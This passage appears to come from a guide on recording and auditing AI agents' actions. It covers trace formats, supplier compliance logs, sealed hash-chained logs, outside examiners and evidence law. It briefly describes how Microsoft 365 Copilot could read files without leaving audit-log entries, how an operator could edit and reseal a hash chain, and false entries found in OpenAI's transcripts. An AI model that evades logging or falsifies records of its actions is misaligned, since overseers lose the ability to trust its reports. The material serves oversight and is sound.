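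Engineers use tracing tools to find out why an agent is slow, expensive or wrong. Code in the harness records each step as a "span", with a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for these attributes so that different tools can read each other's data.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make a tool call's arguments and result optional, and advise against capturing prompts or answers by default. With those defaults, the constructed bank's screening of customer C-20931 might look like this:

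```
operation: execute_tool
tool:      screen_customer
call:      call-48207
start:     09:40:33
end:       09:40:35
```

The span records that the agent called the screening tool, but not whose name it sent or what the company answered. The bank can switch on content capture, or store the content separately and put a reference in the span, as OpenTelemetry advises for production systems with sensitive data. Many operators also keep only a sample of spans to save money. Sampling is fine for measuring speed, but the bank should switch it off for any action that a claim covers.

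TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, reported in August 2026 that the conventions were still in development, so the names may change. A bank that has to read its log in 2035 should record which version of the conventions it used.

How much an outsider can recover also depends on the trace format. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested one sample trace from each of six formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The same program searched each trace for seven facts about a decision. All six traces showed the agent's action, but three lacked the policy that applied, and none showed the model's reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 43% to 86%. The traces were hand-made demonstrations, so these scores are no basis for choosing a supplier. A buyer can still check whether their own traces identify the policy that applied.

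### The AI suppliers' own logs

The large AI suppliers let business customers download records of how their staff and agents use the products. The name "audit log" can mislead, because Anthropic's audit logs record who did what and when but leave out prompts and answers. Customers who want the text need a separate interface, the Compliance API. It used to exclude Cowork and Claude Code, two of the company's agent products, but now returns their prompts, responses and tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

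Those transcripts are for customers on the Enterprise plan. For customers of Anthropic's developer platform, the *Compliance API* offers only the activity feed, a list of account events such as creating a new key. If the hypothetical bank built its own agent on that platform, it would have to record the prompts itself. The feed does include one entry that operators could hardly produce themselves, a record of each time an Anthropic employee accesses customer data. But Anthropic sometimes retires a type of event, as it did with age verifications, and the absence of such events from the feed after that doesn't show that none occurred.

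OpenAI describes its compliance logs as "immutable" files. It keeps them for 30 days and tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. Customers can edit the downloaded copies, so a customer that wants outsiders to trust its copies should send each file's hash to its auditor on the day of the download.

Operators may also be able to delete content held by the supplier. Katagiri tried Anthropic's interface and found that it can delete chats, files and projects as well as retrieve them (*Here's a summary of what you can do with Claude Enterprise's Compliance*, 2026). *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes read and delete permissions for OpenAI's interface. A bank should not give the delete permission to the team that runs the agent.

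Microsoft logs the use of its Copilot assistant automatically and keeps the entries for 180 days by default. The AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, or 181 to 184 days, so the default falls slightly short. *Control 3.1*, a guide for financial firms, warns that a premium licence extends some other records to a year but leaves Copilot's at 180 days unless the customer sets a longer period. Microsoft logs the use of other companies' AI applications only after the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing.

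### The missing entries in Copilot's log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read and summarise a company's files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not notify customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, although it found no report of specific harm.

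Neither a seal nor the fix can supply entries that Copilot never wrote. If a company used Copilot before the fix, a missing entry from that period doesn't show that nobody opened a file through Copilot. The company may not know this unless it is notified. A contract with an AI supplier should require notice of any logging fault, including the dates and types of event affected.

### Gateways

MintMCP, which sells a gateway, promises "complete audit trails" and argues that customers need them because Anthropic's records exclude Cowork. Anthropic has since added Cowork to its records, so buyers should check the dates of such comparisons.

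A gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. Brian Kuan, who develops a rival kind of recorder, made this point under the username brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. If the agent's own code reads a database or writes a file, a gateway in front of the model won't record it.

Some products store events they recorded directly alongside events the operator reported. AgentLair's *EU AI Act Article 12 Compliance for Agentic AI Systems* describes a service that automatically logs the emails and other calls an agent makes through it. For actions outside the service, the operator's code sends AgentLair a line such as "email sent, success", which AgentLair signs and adds to the same chain of entries. The signature proves that AgentLair received this statement, but not that anyone sent the email. Buyers should ask for the two kinds of entry to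 be labelled differently.

AgentLair keeps entries for 30 days on its free plan, a year on its $29-a-month plan, and up to seven years for large customers. The constructed bank screens customer C-20931 in March 2028 and has to keep the record until June 2035, so even seven years would be too short.

### Halo-record, a sealed log

Sealed-log products add hash chains, signatures or receipts. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an internet draft, lists several competing formats and states that its own chaining and signing are not new. Kuan's Halo-record is a useful product to study because it is free and small, and because Kuan discloses most of its limits.

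The package runs inside the agent's software and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, as Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, explains. It works like this:

1. The recorder hashes the arguments and writes a redacted summary, so that raw values stay out of the log.
2. It converts the line to a standard layout and adds it to a SHA-256 hash chain, which anyone with the file can check without a key or an account.
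3. If the operator chooses, an outside witness regularly stores a checkpoint, made up of the number of lines and the latest hash.

In the bank example, a supervisor could hash the name and date of birth that the agent should have sent and compare the result with the log. If the hashes differ, the supervisor can't tell from the log what the agent sent. The difference might be harmless, because "2 May 1990" and "1990-05-02" have different hashes. The bank therefore still needs the original values in another system. It should also ask whether the hashes are salted. It should test the redaction too, because redaction that looks for common formats may miss an ordinary name.

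The *halo-record* documentation advertises an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit". This is true only with an outside witness. The documentation says that an operator can delete a bad day's records and reseal the chain, but also says that a chain the operator holds proves that nobody edited it. A commenter on Hacker News rightly asked why the operator couldn't edit an entry and reseal the chain in the same way.

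The documentation also credits the witness with proving completeness, but a witness can't reveal a line that the recorder never wrote.

No well-known organisation ran a witness when Kuan presented the project, and Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness. The protocol is open and a witness receives only a count and a hash, so a bank could have its auditor run one instead of waiting.

### Is it enough that a log exists?

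*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether simple signs, such as the presence of a trace, show that records can answer questions about a decision. Its 64 invented cases are made from eight kinds of agent record. Each kind appears once in full and seven times with a fault, such as a missing approval or entries that disagree about who acted. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence to answer the questions.

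| Rule for accepting a record | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 (75% of all cases) |
| The record fits its schema | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger, such as a signed or hash-chained log, exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard types of document exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the validator for its format | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's own scorer | 8 | 0 |

The ledger rule accepted every case in which the policy or the approval was missing.

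These percentages are not error rates for real products, because Solozobov decided how often each fault occurs and made the first three rules weak on purpose. For each type of fault, each of these rules was either right in all eight cases or wrong in all eight, so the 64 cases provide little more information than eight would. Solozobov's scorer did no better than two much simpler rules at deciding which cases to accept. The scorer also tries to identify what is missing, but was right about only 56% of the individual properties. The benchmark is still a sound reason for a buyer to look for the required fields in an actual entry.

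Buyers often can't check what an agent records before they sign, because suppliers publish so little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Ten offered detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summaries of their reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. They found no public information for 135 of 240 fields about safety.

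ChatGPT Agent was a useful exception, as the only agent in the index that cryptographically signed its web requests. A website that keeps such a request can later show which product it came from. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and some have improved since, so a missing field doesn't prove that a feature is missing, and the buyer has to ask about it.

### Test claims of Article 12 compliance

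AgentLair states that it "already does what Article 12 requires". Several of the requirements it lists are not in the article:

| AgentLair's reading | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Logs must be tamper-evident | Article 12 doesn't mention this |
| Article 12(2) requires the actor, the time to the millisecond, the action, the resource and the outcome | Article 12(2) sets three purposes and no fields |
| Article 12(4) sets a six-month minimum | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph, and the minimum is in Articles 19 and 26 |
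| Logs "automatically generated by that system" must be independent of the system | The words suggest that the system generates its own logs |
| The deadline is 2 December 2027 and, further down the same page, 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

AgentLair's product may still be useful, because a company other than the operator writes part of the log. AgentLair also offers receipts from a transparency service that it calls independent, but it tells regulators to verify them with AgentLair's own public key. A buyer should ask who runs that service and who holds its signing key.

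Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by the developer of a signing product, reports the wording of Article 12 more carefully. But it claims that any product that follows its signing pattern will satisfy the purpose of Article 12. Signatures can't do this if the log lacks the relevant events. AAIF, an industry foundation that promotes open standards for agents, rightly warns that following an open specification does not automatically prove legal compliance.

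### What certificates examine

Suppliers often offer a SOC 2 report in place of an inspection. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls, such as how it grants and removes access, at one date. A Type 2 report also covers how those controls worked over a period. According to *Codex Enterprise Compliance*, OpenAI's latest Type 2 report as of early 2026 covered January to June 2025 and four subjects: security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It did not cover SOC 2's fifth subject, processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. Of the five, that subject is the closest to what someone checking an agent wants to know.

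ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certifiers check whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. They may look at a few records to see whether these processes work, but they don't certify the actions of a particular agent.

Newer schemes focus on agents themselves. Kuan told Zorz that one of them, AIUC-1, now requires tamper-evident logs of what an agent does. The requirement is sensible, though Kuan has an interest in it. Such a certificate can show that an assessor found a sealed log in place, but not what the log contains after the assessment or whether the recorder missed something.

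In the constructed bank example, suppose the agent's vendor has a clean SOC 2 report for the first half of 2027. The man who complained wants to know what happened on 10 January 2028. The report doesn't cover that date, and even if it did, the auditor would have tested a sample of controls and probably never seen his account. To answer him, the bank would still need the log entry and a record from a second writer.

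Controls over who can edit the log, deploy a new harness or use the signing key affect how far anyone can trust an agent's runtime record. A certificate is useful evidence about those controls if it covers the right product and dates. Kuan argues on Hacker News that controls predict less when the software is an agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. That is right, but Kuan goes too far in concluding that only runtime behaviour is worth auditing.

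### A buyer's test

| Ask the seller | An answer that should worry you |
|---|---|
| Can I see the entry for a real tool call, recorded with the default settings? | A screenshot of a dashboard, or an entry without arguments and results |
| Which of my agent's actions would you miss? | "None", with no account of how the product blocks other routes |
| Who can edit or delete an entry, including your own staff? | "Nobody, it's immutable" |
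| Who outside your company holds checkpoints? | "We run the witness ourselves" |
| Can my auditor verify an entry without your software or a login? | "Our dashboard shows that it's valid" |
| How long do you keep entries on this plan, and can I export them? | A period shorter than your legal duty, with no complete export |
| How would I learn that your log had missed events? | "We would fix it straight away" |
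| Which words of the law require this feature? | A paragraph that doesn't exist |
| Which product and dates does your certificate cover? | "The whole company is certified" |

A buyer will learn more from a short trial than from the answers. The buyer can have the agent carry out 20 harmless actions on test accounts, including one that the harness refuses, one that times out and one that bypasses the gateway, then export the log and compare it with the tools' own records. The buyer can also change an entry in a copy of the log, recompute all the later hashes and run the seller's verifier on the copy. If the verifier accepts it, the seal doesn't protect against undetected changes by whoever holds the log.

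## Have an outsider examine the record

A buyer's trial with 20 test actions shows what a product records, but not whether the constructed bank screened the 1,200 customers whose accounts its agent opened in March 2028. Someone outside the bank has to examine the actual records to find that out.

The IAASB, the international board that sets auditing standards, has a standard for accountants checking claims that aren't about past financial results, *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), or ISAE 3000. Before accepting the work, the examiner must establish that the criteria are suitable and that the evidence is likely to be available. According to Ciferi, an online guide to the standard, an examiner who expects the client's restrictions to prevent any conclusion must decline the work unless the law requires it. A bank that won't let anyone contact its screening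 company may therefore be unable to get an ISAE 3000 report on its screening claim.

### The examination, step by step

For the hypothetical bank's claim that it screened every new customer, the work could go like this:

1. **Agree on the criteria and the decision rule.** The bank and the examiner sign the auditable claim before anyone opens a record. They also settle awkward cases, such as a query that timed out.
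2. **Secure access to each writer's records.** The examiner gets the ledger from the accounts department and the query log directly from the screening company, preferably on the same day. The examiner hashes each file on arrival and gives its writer the hash, so that nobody can swap the file later, including the examiner.
3. **Verify the seals.** A program recomputes the hash chain and compares it with the checkpoints that an outsider has held since March.
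4. **Reconcile in both directions.** The examiner matches the ledger and the company's log with the harness's log and lists every entry that has no counterpart.
5. **Test the exceptions.** If the agent team blames a mistyped customer number for an unscreened account, the examiner asks the screening company to search for the name and date of birth.
6. **Report.** The examiner states the verdict, the evidence for it and what the records could not settle.

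Programs should do the matching, because people and models missed many of the altered records in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

Readers should check which level of assurance the examiner's report gives. Under ISAE 3000, "reasonable assurance" leads to a positive conclusion, for example that the bank screened every customer. With "limited assurance", the examiner does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Readers learn little from that conclusion if the examiner never saw the screening company's log.

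### How to report a gap

In the constructed reconciliation, the company's complete log had no screening for two of the 1,200 customers. The claim covers "every" account, so the verdict is "contradicted". The report should also give the numbers, because a supervisor will treat two unscreened customers differently from 600.

Now suppose that the examiner had found no unscreened customers, but the screening company had lost its log for 17 March, when the agent opened 40 accounts. The report could read:

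The March claim is undecidable because the screening company's log for 17 March is missing. Of the 1,200 accounts, 1,160 met the policy. The examination also found that the company lost the log on 2 April during a software update, before the bank's examiner asked for it on 9 May.

A finding of "supported, with a minor exception" would be wrong, because nobody knows whether the agent screened those 40 customers. The company's invoice might show 40 queries for that day, but not whose names they contained.

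The examiner should report a lost log as a separate finding and include the dates. A log that disappears a week after a complaint looks more suspicious than one that disappears before anyone asks for it. The examiner should also check whether losses cluster around disputed accounts.

Zhao cautions that these verdicts are not assurance opinions. In an ISAE 3000 report, the examiner would probably give a qualified conclusion ("except for the accounts opened on 17 March") or decline to conclude if the gap affected most of the month.

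### What a sample of 60 can show

Auditors often test a sample. Suppose the examiner picks 60 of the constructed bank's 1,200 accounts at random and finds a valid screening for each. If a share p of all accounts is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones is about (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below roughly 5%, which still leaves room for more than 50 unscreened customers. (A handy shortcut for a sample without exceptions is to divide three by the sample size.)

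Rare faults are worse. If two accounts are faulty, the chance that the sample misses both is 1,140/1,200 × 1,139/1,199, or about 90%.

| Faulty accounts among 1,200 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 60 | 96% |

The examiner would have to check 932 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two, so it makes more sense to check them all.

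Full reconciliation is worth doing when two writers each hold electronic records with a shared reference and a single fault would matter. Once the examiner has both files, matching 1,200 entries by program takes little more effort than matching 60. The sanctions screenings clearly meet these conditions, and payments or emails to outsiders would too.

Sampling is better for work that needs a person's judgement, such as comparing the passport photo with the applicant's face. The examiner should draw the sample from the ledger rather than the harness's log, because an account missing from the log could never be picked. Sampling separately before and after each software update also helps, because if an update on 20 March broke something, most of the faults will be in the last third of the month.

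### Who could do the work

| Examiner | Good at | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Confirmations, reconciliation and reports that other institutions recognise | Often lacks people who can read a harness's code |
| Notified body, which a national authority designates to assess products under EU law | Checking a system against the AI Act before release | Does not normally look into one customer's case |
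| Supervisor | Demanding records that the bank would rather keep to itself | Chooses its own priorities and has limited staff |
| Specialist AI auditor | Testing the agent, reading its code, re-running the model | No common licence, and access usually depends on the client |

An accounting firm that lacks technical knowledge can hire outside experts. Amendments by the IAASB (2026) align ISAE 3000 with new ethics rules on using such experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. A firm that brings in a cryptographer has to consider the cryptographer's objectivity as well as competence, so someone who helped design the bank's log would be a poor choice.

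OpenAI invited specialists of this kind, researchers from METR, to investigate its July 2026 incident. They reported false entries in OpenAI's transcripts, so an invited examiner can publish unwelcome findings. But the decision to invite them was OpenAI's, and an operator with more to hide might not have invited anyone.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

An examiner chosen and paid by the bank has a reason to keep the bank happy. In May 2024 the SEC charged the American audit firm BF Borgers with failing to follow auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The companies that hired BF Borgers could have asked for its working papers and still not discovered the problem,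 because the papers themselves were false.

That case doesn't prove that client payment causes bad audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides better evidence from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

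In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority can already order a "skilled person" review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself, at the bank's expense. Having the regulator choose the reviewer would suit the hypothetical bank, because the customer who distrusts the bank has no say over whom it hires.

Proposals for AI are less developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) suggests grading audits of leading AI companies by how much assurance they provide, from a short review of a system to continuous checks that would stay reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Readers would then at least know how thorough each audit was. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers seeking that protection could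 choose the most lenient certifier unless the state repeated some of the checks.

The risk of being sued gives an examiner another reason to be careful, but that risk comes mostly from the client. Engagement letters usually cap what the client can recover and disclaim responsibility to everyone else. If an agent opened an account in a man's name and the examiner missed it, he probably couldn't sue the examiner. A supervisor or large customer that intends to rely on a report should ask to be named as an addressee before the work starts.

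### What the bank can check itself

In-house checkers can find a fault the next morning, which an annual examiner can't. If the hypothetical bank's internal audit team reconciles the ledger with the screening company's log every night, it can stop the agent after two customers have gone unscreened. An outsider who arrives in May can only count how many were missed. In-house checking also keeps passports and payslips inside the bank, and costs less.

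An examination works best when the examiners don't answer to the team responsible for the agent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models separates these roles for the companies with the riskiest models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, lists them as risk ownership and risk assurance. But a separate in-house team won't satisfy someone who suspects the bank's management.

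The bank can have internal audit run the nightly check and an outsider repeat it once a year for a few days that the outsider chooses. The outsider gets the records directly from their writers, and can also plant a few faults in test accounts to see whether the nightly check reports them.

### How American courts treat the record

Before a jury sees a log, a federal court considers separately whether the log is what the party offering it says it is and whether the hearsay rule excludes it.

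Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Times and status codes that a machine produces usually fall outside the rule, because no person made a statement. The reason that employee 417 typed for approving an overdraft is a person's statement. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) admits such an entry as a business record if:

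- someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information, at or near the time
- the bank kept it in the course of its regular business
- making such entries was the bank's regular practice
- the other side does not show that the source or circumstances make it untrustworthy

The bank would have trouble showing that a summary it writes after the man complains meets the "regular practice" condition. The man could also use the eight screenings missing from the harness's log to argue that the log isn't trustworthy. If he offers the bank's own entries as evidence against the bank, he normally doesn't need Rule 803(6), because the hearsay rule doesn't cover an opponent's statements.

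Under two rules from 2017, parties don't need to call a witness just to confirm where a file came from. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify that the record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy matches the original data, usually because their hashes are the same. The party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

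Neither certificate proves that an entry is true. If an administrator at the constructed bank edited the log before a technician copied it, the hashes of the original and the copy would still match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability.

The committee has drafted Rule 707 for AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The rule wouldn't cover the agent's entry "account opened 09:41:08", but it would probably cover the agent's conclusion that a passport is genuine. Under the May 2026 redraft, a party offering that conclusion as evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone independent of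 the developer has evaluated it.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee chose not to advance it in May, and its parent committee sent it back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

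A companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), would require a party to present real evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item before the other side had to prove the item more likely than not authentic. The committee has not advanced that draft either, so an operator preparing for an American court should plan around the existing rules.

### When a European defendant withholds the log

In the EU, refusing to hand over a log can damage a defendant's case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

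Take the constructed clinic's patient, who told her doctor about her penicillin allergy and later had a severe reaction. If the clinic is in the EU and she sues the agent's vendor, the evidence rules work like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the recording and the referral.
2. At her request, the court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
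3. If the vendor fails to disclose the harness's log, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. The court also presumes that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. The vendor can rebut both presumptions, for instance with a saved draft that shows the doctor deleting the allergy.

The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which should discourage the vendor from sending her a million lines of raw logs.

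The directive doesn't say what happens if the vendor deleted the log before she sued. The vendor could argue that the log was no longer "at its disposal". She might then rely on another provision, under which the court presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if this is excessively difficult for her to prove and she shows that it is likely. Deleting the log also leaves the vendor without its best rebuttal. She has three years to sue after she knows of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A vendor that keeps logs only for the AI Act's six months therefore takes a risk, although data-protection law still requires it to justify keeping patient data for longer.

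The man at the hypothetical bank would get much less from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell an agent under their own brand.

The directive also needs national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Germany's new rules apply from that date (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not put a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria passes a law, a claimant there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

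The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in fault-based claims, which can cover financial loss where national law allows. The European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents. In October 2026 the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagreed about bringing them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even the withdrawn directive might not have helped the man, because his complaint concerns an identity check that probably isn't high-risk.
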